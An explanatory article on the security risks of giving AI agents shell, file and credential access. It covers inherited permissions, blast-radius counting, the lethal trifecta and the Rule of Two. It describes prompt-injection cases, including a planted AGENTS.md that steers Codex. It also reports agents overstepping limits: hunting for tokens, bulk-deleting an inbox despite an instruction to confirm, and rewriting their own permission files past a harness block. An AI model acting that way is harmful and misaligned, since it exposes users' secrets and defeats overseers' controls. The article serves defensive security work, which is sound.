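# Security risks of widening an AI agent's access to shell commands and API credentials

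## What an AI agent is and whose permissions it acts with

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model chooses. When a program crashes, a chatbot responds with advice, while an agent opens the files, changes the code and runs the program again.

An AI agent needs access to a computer, and often to online accounts. People and organisations tend to grant this access in stages: some files first, then the shell (the command line, through which a program can do almost anything its user account is allowed to do), later the passwords and keys for online services, and in some cases an administrator's role. This is called graduated access when someone decides before each stage whether to go ahead. These decisions are hard because permissions combine, so a small addition can give the agent access to a system nobody meant to open. They also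 depend on knowing whose permissions the agent acts with. In most set-ups, it has nearly all of the user's own permissions.

### The loop in one coding task

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the harness, runs the actions, holds the permissions and returns the results.

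Suppose a developer opens a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's coding agent, uses this task as its example, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same machinery in OpenAI's agent, Codex:

1. The harness puts the request into a prompt, along with a list of the available tools and a note on the current folder and permissions, and sends the prompt to the model.
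2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it requests a run of the project's tests.
3. The harness starts the test program, collects the output and appends it to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and returns further tool calls: search for the file behind the error, read it, edit it, run the tests again.
5. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the developer in place of another tool call.

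One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, Bolin notes. The developer typed four words.

The model only produces text. Every effect on the machine comes from the harness and the programs it starts, so any hard limit has to be enforced at that level or lower. All the information the model receives during a task goes into one growing prompt, which combines the developer's request with error messages and files that strangers may have written. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted text this way.

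### What a command inherits

When one program starts another, the operating system normally runs the new one under the same user account. It checks each attempt to open a file against that account's permissions, whichever program makes it. Anthropic says of its own agent, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The test suite in the example can likewise open any file the developer can, and so can any program the test suite starts.

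On a working developer's laptop, the account brings a good deal with it:

- The home directory, with the user's documents, downloads and other projects, most of which have nothing to do with the failing tests.
- Environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep API keys in them, and any process the agent starts can read the ones it receives, as Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, warns.
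- SSH keys, the files that let the user log in to other machines, and often publish code, without typing a password. Anthropic names them as something a hijacked agent could send out if nothing restricts its network traffic.
- Logged-in cloud tools. After one login, the command-line program of a cloud provider commonly stores a credential on disk and reuses it. A command on the laptop can then change servers in a data centre.

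An approval prompt lets the user stop a command before it starts, but once the command runs, the operating system limits what it can access according to the user account's permissions. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the harness requires approval before its file tools access anything outside the project folder, yet according to Anthropic's security documentation, an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can".

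Alpert (2025) argues in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that desktop systems offer no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank, the cloud credentials and the stray API keys. Separate user accounts would form a real boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one account. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same situation in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, where agents that people install on their own machines, such as OpenClaw, run with the full privileges of whoever launches them.

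An agent inherits all the permissions of the account it runs under unless someone has restricted it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, Codex by default runs local commands in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits access to files and the network.

### Credentials and what they prove

Online services rely on credentials and two separate checks, because they have no record of the user accounts on a laptop. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting that party access to certain information. Showing a passport at a hotel desk is authentication, while being given a key to one room is closer to authorisation.

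An API (application programming interface) lets programs use a service, much as its web pages let people use it. An API key is a long secret string that the service issues to an account holder, whose programs send it with each request. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it. Many API keys also work this way. The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources it permits, which might be as narrow as reading the issues of a single code repository or as broad as changing every repository a company owns.

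Saltzer and Schroeder defined a related idea, the capability, as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to a particular object. Tokens are also hard to forge, but they are easy to copy because a token is text, and a program that can read the text can use it.

If a developer's environment variables contain a broad token, an agent can run a command that uses it to alter another team's repository. The service authenticates the request as the developer's and confirms that the operation is within the token's scope, but neither check tests whether the developer wanted the change. Narrower and shorter-lived credentials reduce what can go wrong, but the service still doesn't check the developer's intent.

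### Two old rules that agents strain

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection, two of which recur in later arguments about agents. Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its current task needs. They say its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when there is no attacker. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent's "always allow" setting does this, because the user judges one command in one situation and the harness applies that judgement to all the later ones.

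Least privilege depends on someone being able to work out which permissions a program needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this is feasible for a phone app. The developer built the app for a fixed set of tasks and chose its permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program that would show what it needs, because the model composes a new sequence of actions for each natural-language request.

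Their example is a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where teams store code and track work. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. The system could wipe the agent's context and derive new permissions only from the new request, which is secure but throws away useful work. It could also keep the context, but then it would derive the new permissions with other people's comments already in that context.

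The same difficulty arises within a single task, such as fixing the failing tests. Until the agent has read the error, neither the model nor the developer can predict whether the fix will need one source file, a new software package or the password to a test database. Developers usually grant enough access in advance to cover all the likely cases, so nearly every task runs with more access than it uses.

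Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is difficult partly because it is hard to decide where to put the check. A browser agent's tool calls may be clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, which show what action is being taken. Checks can also miss some tool calls entirely. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

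The old rules are still useful. Some research designs, such as CaMeL, have the model write its plan as code before anything runs, which gives a checker a program to analyse. Christodorescu and colleagues add that this depends on tools with clear meanings. A shell is close to the worst case, because one tool covers every command on the machine.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can do harm with authority it legitimately holds. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler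 had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. For anyone widening an agent's access, the most important part of Hardy's account is that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong, without any change to it, when the staff added the permission.

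An AI agent acts on a user's behalf with broad authority, and it takes its directions from text. Prompt injection is text planted in something the agent reads that redirects what it does. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies.

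That title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, without separating the two. David C concludes that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. If so, designers should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. This argument is based on how the models work, not on measured attack success rates, which training can lower. It is still a good reason not to rely on the model's resistance alone when granting an agent broad permissions.

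Designers also can't simply forbid agents to follow instructions they come across. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that one GitLab issue may legitimately direct it to another. Attacks differ from legitimate instructions in who wrote the text and how far it shifts the task, and agents have poor information about who wrote it. One of their case studies closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Text planted on a GitHub page steered OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to a second website where the user was already logged in, and then had it paste the user's personal details into a page the attacker controlled. The second website received Operator's requests through the user's valid session.

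### Four reasons for a dangerous action

An agent can also misuse its access with no attacker anywhere near. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. Overeager help. The agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.
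2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything it could read, change or destroy by acting wrongly. A user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job on the shared cluster with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague.
3. Prompt injection. A file that the agent is processing contains an instruction to send customer data to an outside server, to take an example from Anthropic's deployment guide.
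4. A misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. An invented example would be an agent that, while tidying a logging system, deletes the record of its own actions because the record stands in the way of that goal.

Around the time of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, referring only to the models of that period. It blamed overeagerness for the past incidents it cited. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and another tried to restructure a production database. All of this happened inside one company, so it is weak evidence of how often strangers attack agents that read the open web.

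Anthropic's approach is to block the action, whichever of the four causes produced it. But a good track record is better evidence about some causes than others. A few thousand uneventful tasks suggest that honest mistakes are rare on similar tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about injection, since nobody may have tried it yet.

### A perimeter with the actor already inside

A security perimeter is the boundary between what an organisation trusts and what it does not. Firewalls and login pages are designed to stop threats from outside that boundary. An agent starts inside it, because the user launched the agent, it runs under the user's account, and the API keys are already on the disk. When something goes wrong, there may be no break-in to detect, and a server's log may show only the user's name.

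The security perimeter then has to be drawn around the task. Anthropic took this approach in auto mode, where a second model allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver. Its settings classify websites, cloud storage and internal services as "inside" or "external". By default, only the code repository the agent is working in is inside, so the company's own storage counts as external until someone lists it.

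Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose requests all pass through the kernel, the system's privileged core. In their proposal, the harness acts as the kernel. But a real kernel runs with higher privileges than the programs it controls, so they cannot rewrite it. In all four agents they studied, file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe local agents as lacking an internal boundary to contain a fault. A check running at that level can catch plenty of mistakes, but a command running under the user's account may be able to edit the check's settings. Limits are firmer when the operating system or the remote service enforces them from outside that account's reach.

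## Setting the order of grants and measuring what each one adds

People who widen an agent's access tend to do it in the same order, because each grant removes the obstacle that stopped the agent after the last one. An agent that can read code but not change it can only suggest a fix. Once it can change the code, it still can't tell whether the fix works until someone lets it run the tests. The usual ladder looks like this:

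1. Read project files. The agent explains the code and proposes changes, which the user makes.
2. Write project files. The agent makes the changes itself.
3. Run named commands. The user lists a few commands, such as the one that starts the tests, and the harness runs only those.
4. Use an open shell. The agent composes its own commands, with no list to limit them.
5. Reach the network. Commands can download packages, read web pages and contact online services.
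6. Hold credentials. Someone deliberately gives the agent a key or token, perhaps for a database.
7. Hold administrator roles. The agent can change other people's access, or the production systems that customers depend on.

The amount of access each numbered step adds depends on what the agent already has. Permission to run the tests (step 3) covers a single command, but the tests are files in the project, so an agent that can write files (step 2) can change what that command does. Together the two grants give the agent something close to an open shell without anyone having approved one.

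An open shell gives the agent credentials two steps early, before anyone decides to grant them at step 6, because its commands inherit the developer's stored tokens and keys.

An agent's access can also grow after it is granted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, warns that a connector (software that links an agent to another service) that can only read data may gain the ability to write it after an update. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it, and testing capabilities both individually and in combination. For example, it says that a shell combined with unrestricted egress (outbound network traffic from where the agent runs) can bypass higher-level controls.

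### Counting what a grant opens

An agent's blast radius includes whatever its credentials give access to. A reviewer can work it out by listing everything the agent can reach directly and searching those resources for credentials. The reviewer then adds whatever those credentials give access to from where the agent runs, and searches the additions for more credentials, repeating this until a round turns up nothing new.

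In an invented example, a developer lets an agent read a project of 200 files, none of which contains a credential. The developer then adds a shell, whose commands can read three credentials stored elsewhere in the account, for the company's code host, its database server and its package registry, from which programmers install shared code. (The example ignores everything else on the laptop.) The agent can read these credentials but can't use them, because its commands have no network connection. Later the tests need a package from the internet, so the developer turns on network access.

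| Grant | What the developer had in mind | What the agent can newly reach | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Understanding the project | 200 files | 200 |
| Shell | Running the tests | 3 credentials | 203 |
| Network | Downloading one package | 40 repositories, 12 databases, 1 package registry | 256 |

The grant labelled "network" has added 53 resources that nobody listed.

Network access adds 53 resources only if the agent already has the shell. If the developer had turned on the network first, it would have added none, because the agent would have had no credentials to use. Starting from the 200 files, the shell alone adds three items and the network alone adds none, so the total would be 203 if their effects were simply additive. The actual total is 256 because the combination adds another 53, which a review that scores one permission at a time will miss.

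The useful comparison is between everything the agent can reach before the grant and everything it can reach afterwards, and it also helps in choosing a fix. Moving the three credentials out of the agent's reach removes its access to all 53 resources. Replacing the code-host token with one that covers only the project's own repository cuts the 40 repositories to one and the total to 14 resources. A network rule that allows connections only to the package registry leaves just that registry, but the agent still has a credential for it and may be able to publish packages there.

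Later rounds are harder to count. Suppose one of the 40 repositories contains an old key to a cloud account with nine servers. The key and the servers belong in the next round, but nobody can count them until someone has searched the repositories and found the key, so the total is a minimum until then.

The count also treats all resources as equal. A package registry counts as one, although a bad package published there can reach every machine that installs it. A token that can only read 12 databases gets the same score as a token that can delete them. OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" helps here. It is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it meets another independent decision. If an agent can propose a code change but not merge it, the worst it can complete in that repository is a bad proposal. Approval doesn't cover everything, however. A person who checks an agent's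 outgoing messages can stop it from leaking sensitive records that way, but the agent has already read the records and may have another way to disclose them.

OpenAI also separates an agent's "reachable surface" (the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact) from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with the controls enforced. The calculation is worth doing both with and without the controls. In the invented example, the agent can reach 53 outside resources without the registry-only network rule and one with it, so blocking the other 52 depends on that rule working.

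### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Most people who connect a new tool to an agent won't do a full count. Two shorter rules identify combinations that are dangerous no matter how many resources they involve.

The "lethal trifecta" appeared first. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can then direct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. A single tool may supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. An ordinary email account also provides all three, since strangers can write to it, its contents are private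 and it can send messages.

Willison argues that users who combine tools have to avoid the trifecta, because nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from following planted instructions. A filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security, where attackers look for the other 5%. Willison adds in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running log of such cases, that external communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. Planted text can still reach the model and spoil an answer, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out.

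The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that can't send anything to an attacker might still delete a database because a web page told it to. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
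- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes any write, deletion or payment. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, through a person or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant's designers can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real mail. They can restrict C by having a person check each draft or by limiting new messages to trusted recipients. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any text an attacker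 planted would still be in its prompt, but the agent could no longer send data out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state as a property but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading of B, but applying it requires a blast-radius calculation to establish that nothing the agent can change is sensitive.

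Meta also lists risks that the rule doesn't cover, including agent mistakes, excessive privileges and users who confirm a warning without thinking. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent has B and C, so it can change production systems, and filters let it read only material from trusted authors. An outsider would struggle to redirect this agent, but it could still take a production system down by running the wrong command.

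Both rules produce the same result whether a credential gives access to one repository or 40. A blast-radius calculation counts what an agent could damage but leaves out who could steer it, so the rules and the calculation work better together. In the invented example, turning on the network gives access to 53 resources and also completes the trifecta, because commands can now bring in text written by strangers and send the developer's files out.

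Some users may no longer need rules this strict. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of auto mode, its approval classifier for Claude Code. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Willison would like this to be true but wants more independent confirmation, and plans to keep working on ways to run agents without access to harmful tools or data. An October 2025 study that Willison had described earlier supports this caution. In it, 14 researchers, some of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Auto mode is newer and its result is real progress, but a test of 72 scenarios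 can't rule out a successful attack in another scenario, and that remaining doubt matters more when the agent's access could do more damage.

### OpenClaw, one account at a time

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, works through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and can manage email and calendars, browse the web and run programs. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that it is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life, which gives the owner a reason to keep connecting accounts.

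The credentials for each new account end up in the same place, even though adding an account can feel like a small, separate decision. OpenClaw's documentation lists where the program keeps credentials for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and the AI model's provider. OpenClaw also stores transcripts of past sessions, which any process with access to those files can read. An email account is a particularly large addition, because other services send their password-reset messages there.

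The May 2026 version of the same documentation advises users to start with "the smallest access that still works" and widen it as they gain confidence. Yet the default for a single trusted user allowed the agent to run commands on the host computer without asking. The developers describe this as an intentional choice about the user experience. Anyone who accepted the default started at step 4 of the ladder, before they had any experience to base their confidence on.

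Sharing the agent also widens access. If several people can message one OpenClaw agent that has tools, each can direct it to use the same permissions. Keeping their conversations separate helps with privacy but doesn't give each person separate permissions on the machine. A colleague with no access to the owner's files may be able to reach them through the agent, which makes it a confused deputy.

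The best-known failures involved OpenClaw's browser-based control panel. On an ordinary installation, only programs on the same computer can connect to it by default, but many users put it on the public internet. Krebs on Security reported a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, that a misconfigured panel let outsiders read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it used, as well as months of private messages. They could also change what the owner saw. O'Reilly found hundreds of such panels in a cursory search. The security of every connected account depended on restricting access to the panel.

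Several security companies published much larger numbers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reported more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. By 12 February, Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* put the total above 135,000.

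These are counts of installations that a stranger could find, but not necessarily use. Censys noted that most of the ones it saw still required a token. A token doesn't help, though, if the software behind it has a flaw. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable, and warned that many exposed installations had flaws that let an outsider run code on the machine. An attacker who does so gets whatever access the agent has.

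The way someone installs the program also affects which connections it accepts. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, ordinary installations still accept only local connections by default, but container images, which run the program separately from the rest of the machine, accept outside connections. The page tells users to add authentication. A user might reasonably choose a container for safety and end up with a more exposed panel.

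OpenClaw has also done damage with no attacker involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told it to confirm before acting, but it deleted messages from her inbox in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was text in a prompt, and the agent still had permission to delete messages. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two is meant to prevent this, since the harm didn't depend on a planted instruction.

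### What the cyber agencies advise and how operators answer

In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the actions come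 from a trusted agent.

The tool's own job was low-risk, but its blast radius was that of the agent using it. The scenario also shows that the consequences of a failure can grow without any new grants, because the procurement agent's errors can spread further through each agent that starts to rely on it.

The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy. They say organisations should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand their scope, and roll back access after failures. But in the introduction they also say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If that limit is permanent, an agent could take on more routine work or need fewer approvals, but it could never be given access to the financial systems in the agencies' own scenario.

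Other parts of the guidance suggest that the limit to low-risk tasks isn't permanent. In the conclusion, the agencies tell organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. They also recommend temporary credentials for privileged actions and human approval for high-impact ones, advice that would have little use if agents never did such work. And they note at the start that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. The guidance makes most sense if read as limiting agents to low-risk tasks while security practices and evaluation methods are immature. But the agencies don't say what evidence would justify lifting that limit.

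Sorting tasks by risk can also overlook what the agent is able to reach. Fixing the failing tests is a low-risk task by most standards, but in the invented example the agent doing it could reach 12 databases. The advice is safer if "low-risk" describes everything the agent can reach while it works, as well as what the user asked for.

Companies with agents in production tend to limit the effects of an agent's work. OpenAI's guide, published three months after the agencies' guidance, doesn't respond to it directly, but one of its main examples is an agent that does a sensitive task, processing invoices. That agent is authorized to pay approved invoices. If it finds that a subscription is about to lapse, it should stop and ask, even when the supplier and amount are both permitted, because renewing would commit the company to a new contract. An independent control has to enforce this, since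 the agent might infer that the renewal is part of its job. Anthropic's staff describe a similar reliance on controls. Asked how the company runs Claude Code safely, they told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in advice that allows wider use. Their approach also demands more of the customer. OpenAI's works only if somebody has tested the payment controls, including with malicious text in the agent's inputs, whereas keeping an agent away from payments works even if those controls contain a mistake. The agencies' stricter wording is the better guide for an organisation that can't run such tests.

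OpenAI asks for an "expansion gate" before an agent's reach increases. The organisation should document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. OpenAI also calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. That would have caught a new tool in the procurement agent's workflow, but it might have missed the other agents' growing trust in its output, because that trust could grow without any new grant.

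## Granting access to files

Reading and writing carry different risks, even in the same folder. An agent that can only read a project can't damage it, but whatever it reads goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers. An agent that can write files may change what other programs do later, including programs it has no permission to run.

Not all agents let users grant read and edit access separately. In Microsoft's editor VS Code, users of the Copilot agent approve reads and edits separately, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The command-line version of Copilot asks once whether the user trusts a directory, and GitHub says the answer controls where the agent can read, modify and execute files. In Claude Code's manual mode, reads go ahead without a prompt but most edits need approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

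### Secrets that leave with the prompt

When an agent opens a file, the harness sends the contents to the model in the prompt, as it does with test output. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* points out that the model's provider may host it elsewhere even when the agent edits only local files. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands doesn't keep file contents from reaching the provider, because the harness makes the request to the model. In the earlier invented example, the provider would have received copies of the three credentials as soon as the agent opened the files, even before its commands had a network connection.

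Many projects keep secrets in an environment file, usually called .env, which holds the settings a program loads when it starts. The file often contains database passwords alongside harmless options such as the display language. An agent fixing a failing test has a good reason to open this file, and Claude Code's auto mode lets it do so by default.

In November 2026 TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a case found by the security company NordLayer. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an external AI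 service. When it then started work in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it collected all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. The assistant told the engineer, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output," and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

In an incident reported by TechRadar, an AI assistant needed one token from a file, but permission to read the file gave it access to every line, including passwords. No attacker was involved, and TechRadar reported no misuse of the passwords. Removing the file didn't help, because the task still required a token and the assistant looked for one elsewhere. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika said that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so a warning given in one session may have no effect in the next.

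The harm a copy at the provider can do depends on who keeps it and for how long. 一色 (Isshiki), in *Claude Code「今後確認しない」の意外なワナ*, describes two recent thefts that used such copies. In late October 2026, attackers broke into Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, obtained stored records of past agent sessions, and used credentials left in them to get further in. At Together AI, which runs models for other companies, an intruder downloaded samples of customers' prompts, searched them for credentials and tried the ones that turned up.

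Agents also copy secrets into new files. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness can save the full command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including those in Git history, shared settings and conversation logs. Boris Cherny, a developer of Claude Code, replied that the file is meant to stay on the user's machine and that the leaks came from people creating and committing it by hand. That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude had co-authored commits changing the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced. Isshiki reports that a later search by another company, GitGuardian,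 found 31,088 credentials in files of the same kind, 5,343 of which still worked.

Instruction files, which many agents load at the start of a session, are a smaller source of keys. Radware's *The New .env* found confirmed or possible keys in 0.69% of 14,289 files named AGENT.md and 0.48% of 29,609 named GEMINI.md.

### Files that turn an edit into a command

Write access can give an agent a delayed way to run commands. Some project files are programs, or list programs for other software to start. An agent that can edit these files can add a command that runs later, with the permissions of whoever builds the project or opens the editor.

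Claude Code has a list of "protected paths", files and folders where the harness doesn't automatically approve a write except when the user has turned permission checks off. The list covers some of the risky kinds of file but not all:

| Kind of file | What acts on it | On Claude Code's protected list? |
|---|---|---|
| Build scripts, such as a Makefile or package.json | The build tool, when someone builds or tests the project | No |
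| Version-control hooks and settings | Git, during routine operations such as saving a change | Yes |
| Editor settings | The editor, sometimes as soon as the file changes | Yes |
| Tool-server configuration | The harness, which starts the programs named there | Yes |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The model, which treats them as guidance | No |
| The agent's own settings | The harness, when it decides what needs approval | Yes |

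A hook is a program that other software runs automatically at a set moment, such as just before Git saves a change. A tool server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The harness starts a tool server by running whatever command the configuration file contains.

Build scripts are probably missing from the list because coding agents edit them so often that a prompt for each edit would be tiresome. But when Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, it can change what the developer's next build will run without anyone approving the change.

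An instruction file can do harm without containing any executable code, because the model follows its instructions. Forever Security, a company that sells protection for coding agents, found a malicious AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without a click. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the firm's tests. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but directed Codex to install a malicious package, and Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

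Claude Code was harder to attack. The researchers had to write a different file for it, which worked about half the time. They designed these attacks to succeed, so the rates are little evidence of how often such files turn up, but they show that an instruction file should be protected as carefully as a program. This applies in auto mode too, where the approval classifier doesn't see the contents of ordinary files the agent reads but does see CLAUDE.md. Anyone who can write to that file can put text in front of both the agent and the classifier that checks it.

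An agent that can write to its permission file effectively holds every permission that file can grant. In *How My AI Agent Hacked Its Own Permissions*, a developer describes an agent that started with no permission to run commands and gradually received permission for a few that manage files in one repository. The developer then asked it to make a weekly job run without prompts. The harness blocked the agent from editing the configuration directly, so the agent combined its file-handling commands to rewrite the configuration and grant itself the missing permissions. This is one person's anecdote, and the developer had asked for the job to run unattended.

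### Protections that missed a file

Vendors have tried to protect these files, but researchers reported three flaws in the protections, which the vendors have since fixed.

In the first, Copilot's agent saved each edit to disk before users could choose to keep or undo it. VS Code reloads its settings when they change, and the settings can include the command that starts a tool server. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains how text planted in a GitHub issue led the agent to change that command, which ran before the user could respond. Other researchers found that the agent could edit a project's settings to switch off approvals altogether. The fix stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project, and a release that GitHub (2025) announced that September added a confirmation before edits to sensitive files. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449*, a November 2025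 entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, covers a mistake in handling file paths that let an attacker bypass the confirmation.

Until version 1.3.9 fixed the flaw, the Cursor editor asked for approval when its agent edited an existing tool-server configuration file but not when it created a new one, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-54135*. Projects with no tool servers were therefore easier to attack, because planted text could lead the agent to create the file, and the commands in it would run without approval.

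Claude Code had nearly the same gap in its sandbox six months later. One of the project's two settings files was always read-only inside the sandbox, but the other had no protection if it didn't exist when the session began. Malicious code in the sandbox could create that file and add hooks, which would run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions the next time Claude Code started. NIST's *CVE-2026-25725* lists version 2.1.2 as the fix.

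In both products, the guard protected a file only if it already existed. A sound rule has to cover the file's location even when nothing exists there yet, and it has to include files that belong to other programs. Before version 2.5, Cursor let its agent change some of Git's settings and hooks, and Git would later run the altered hooks outside the sandbox, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

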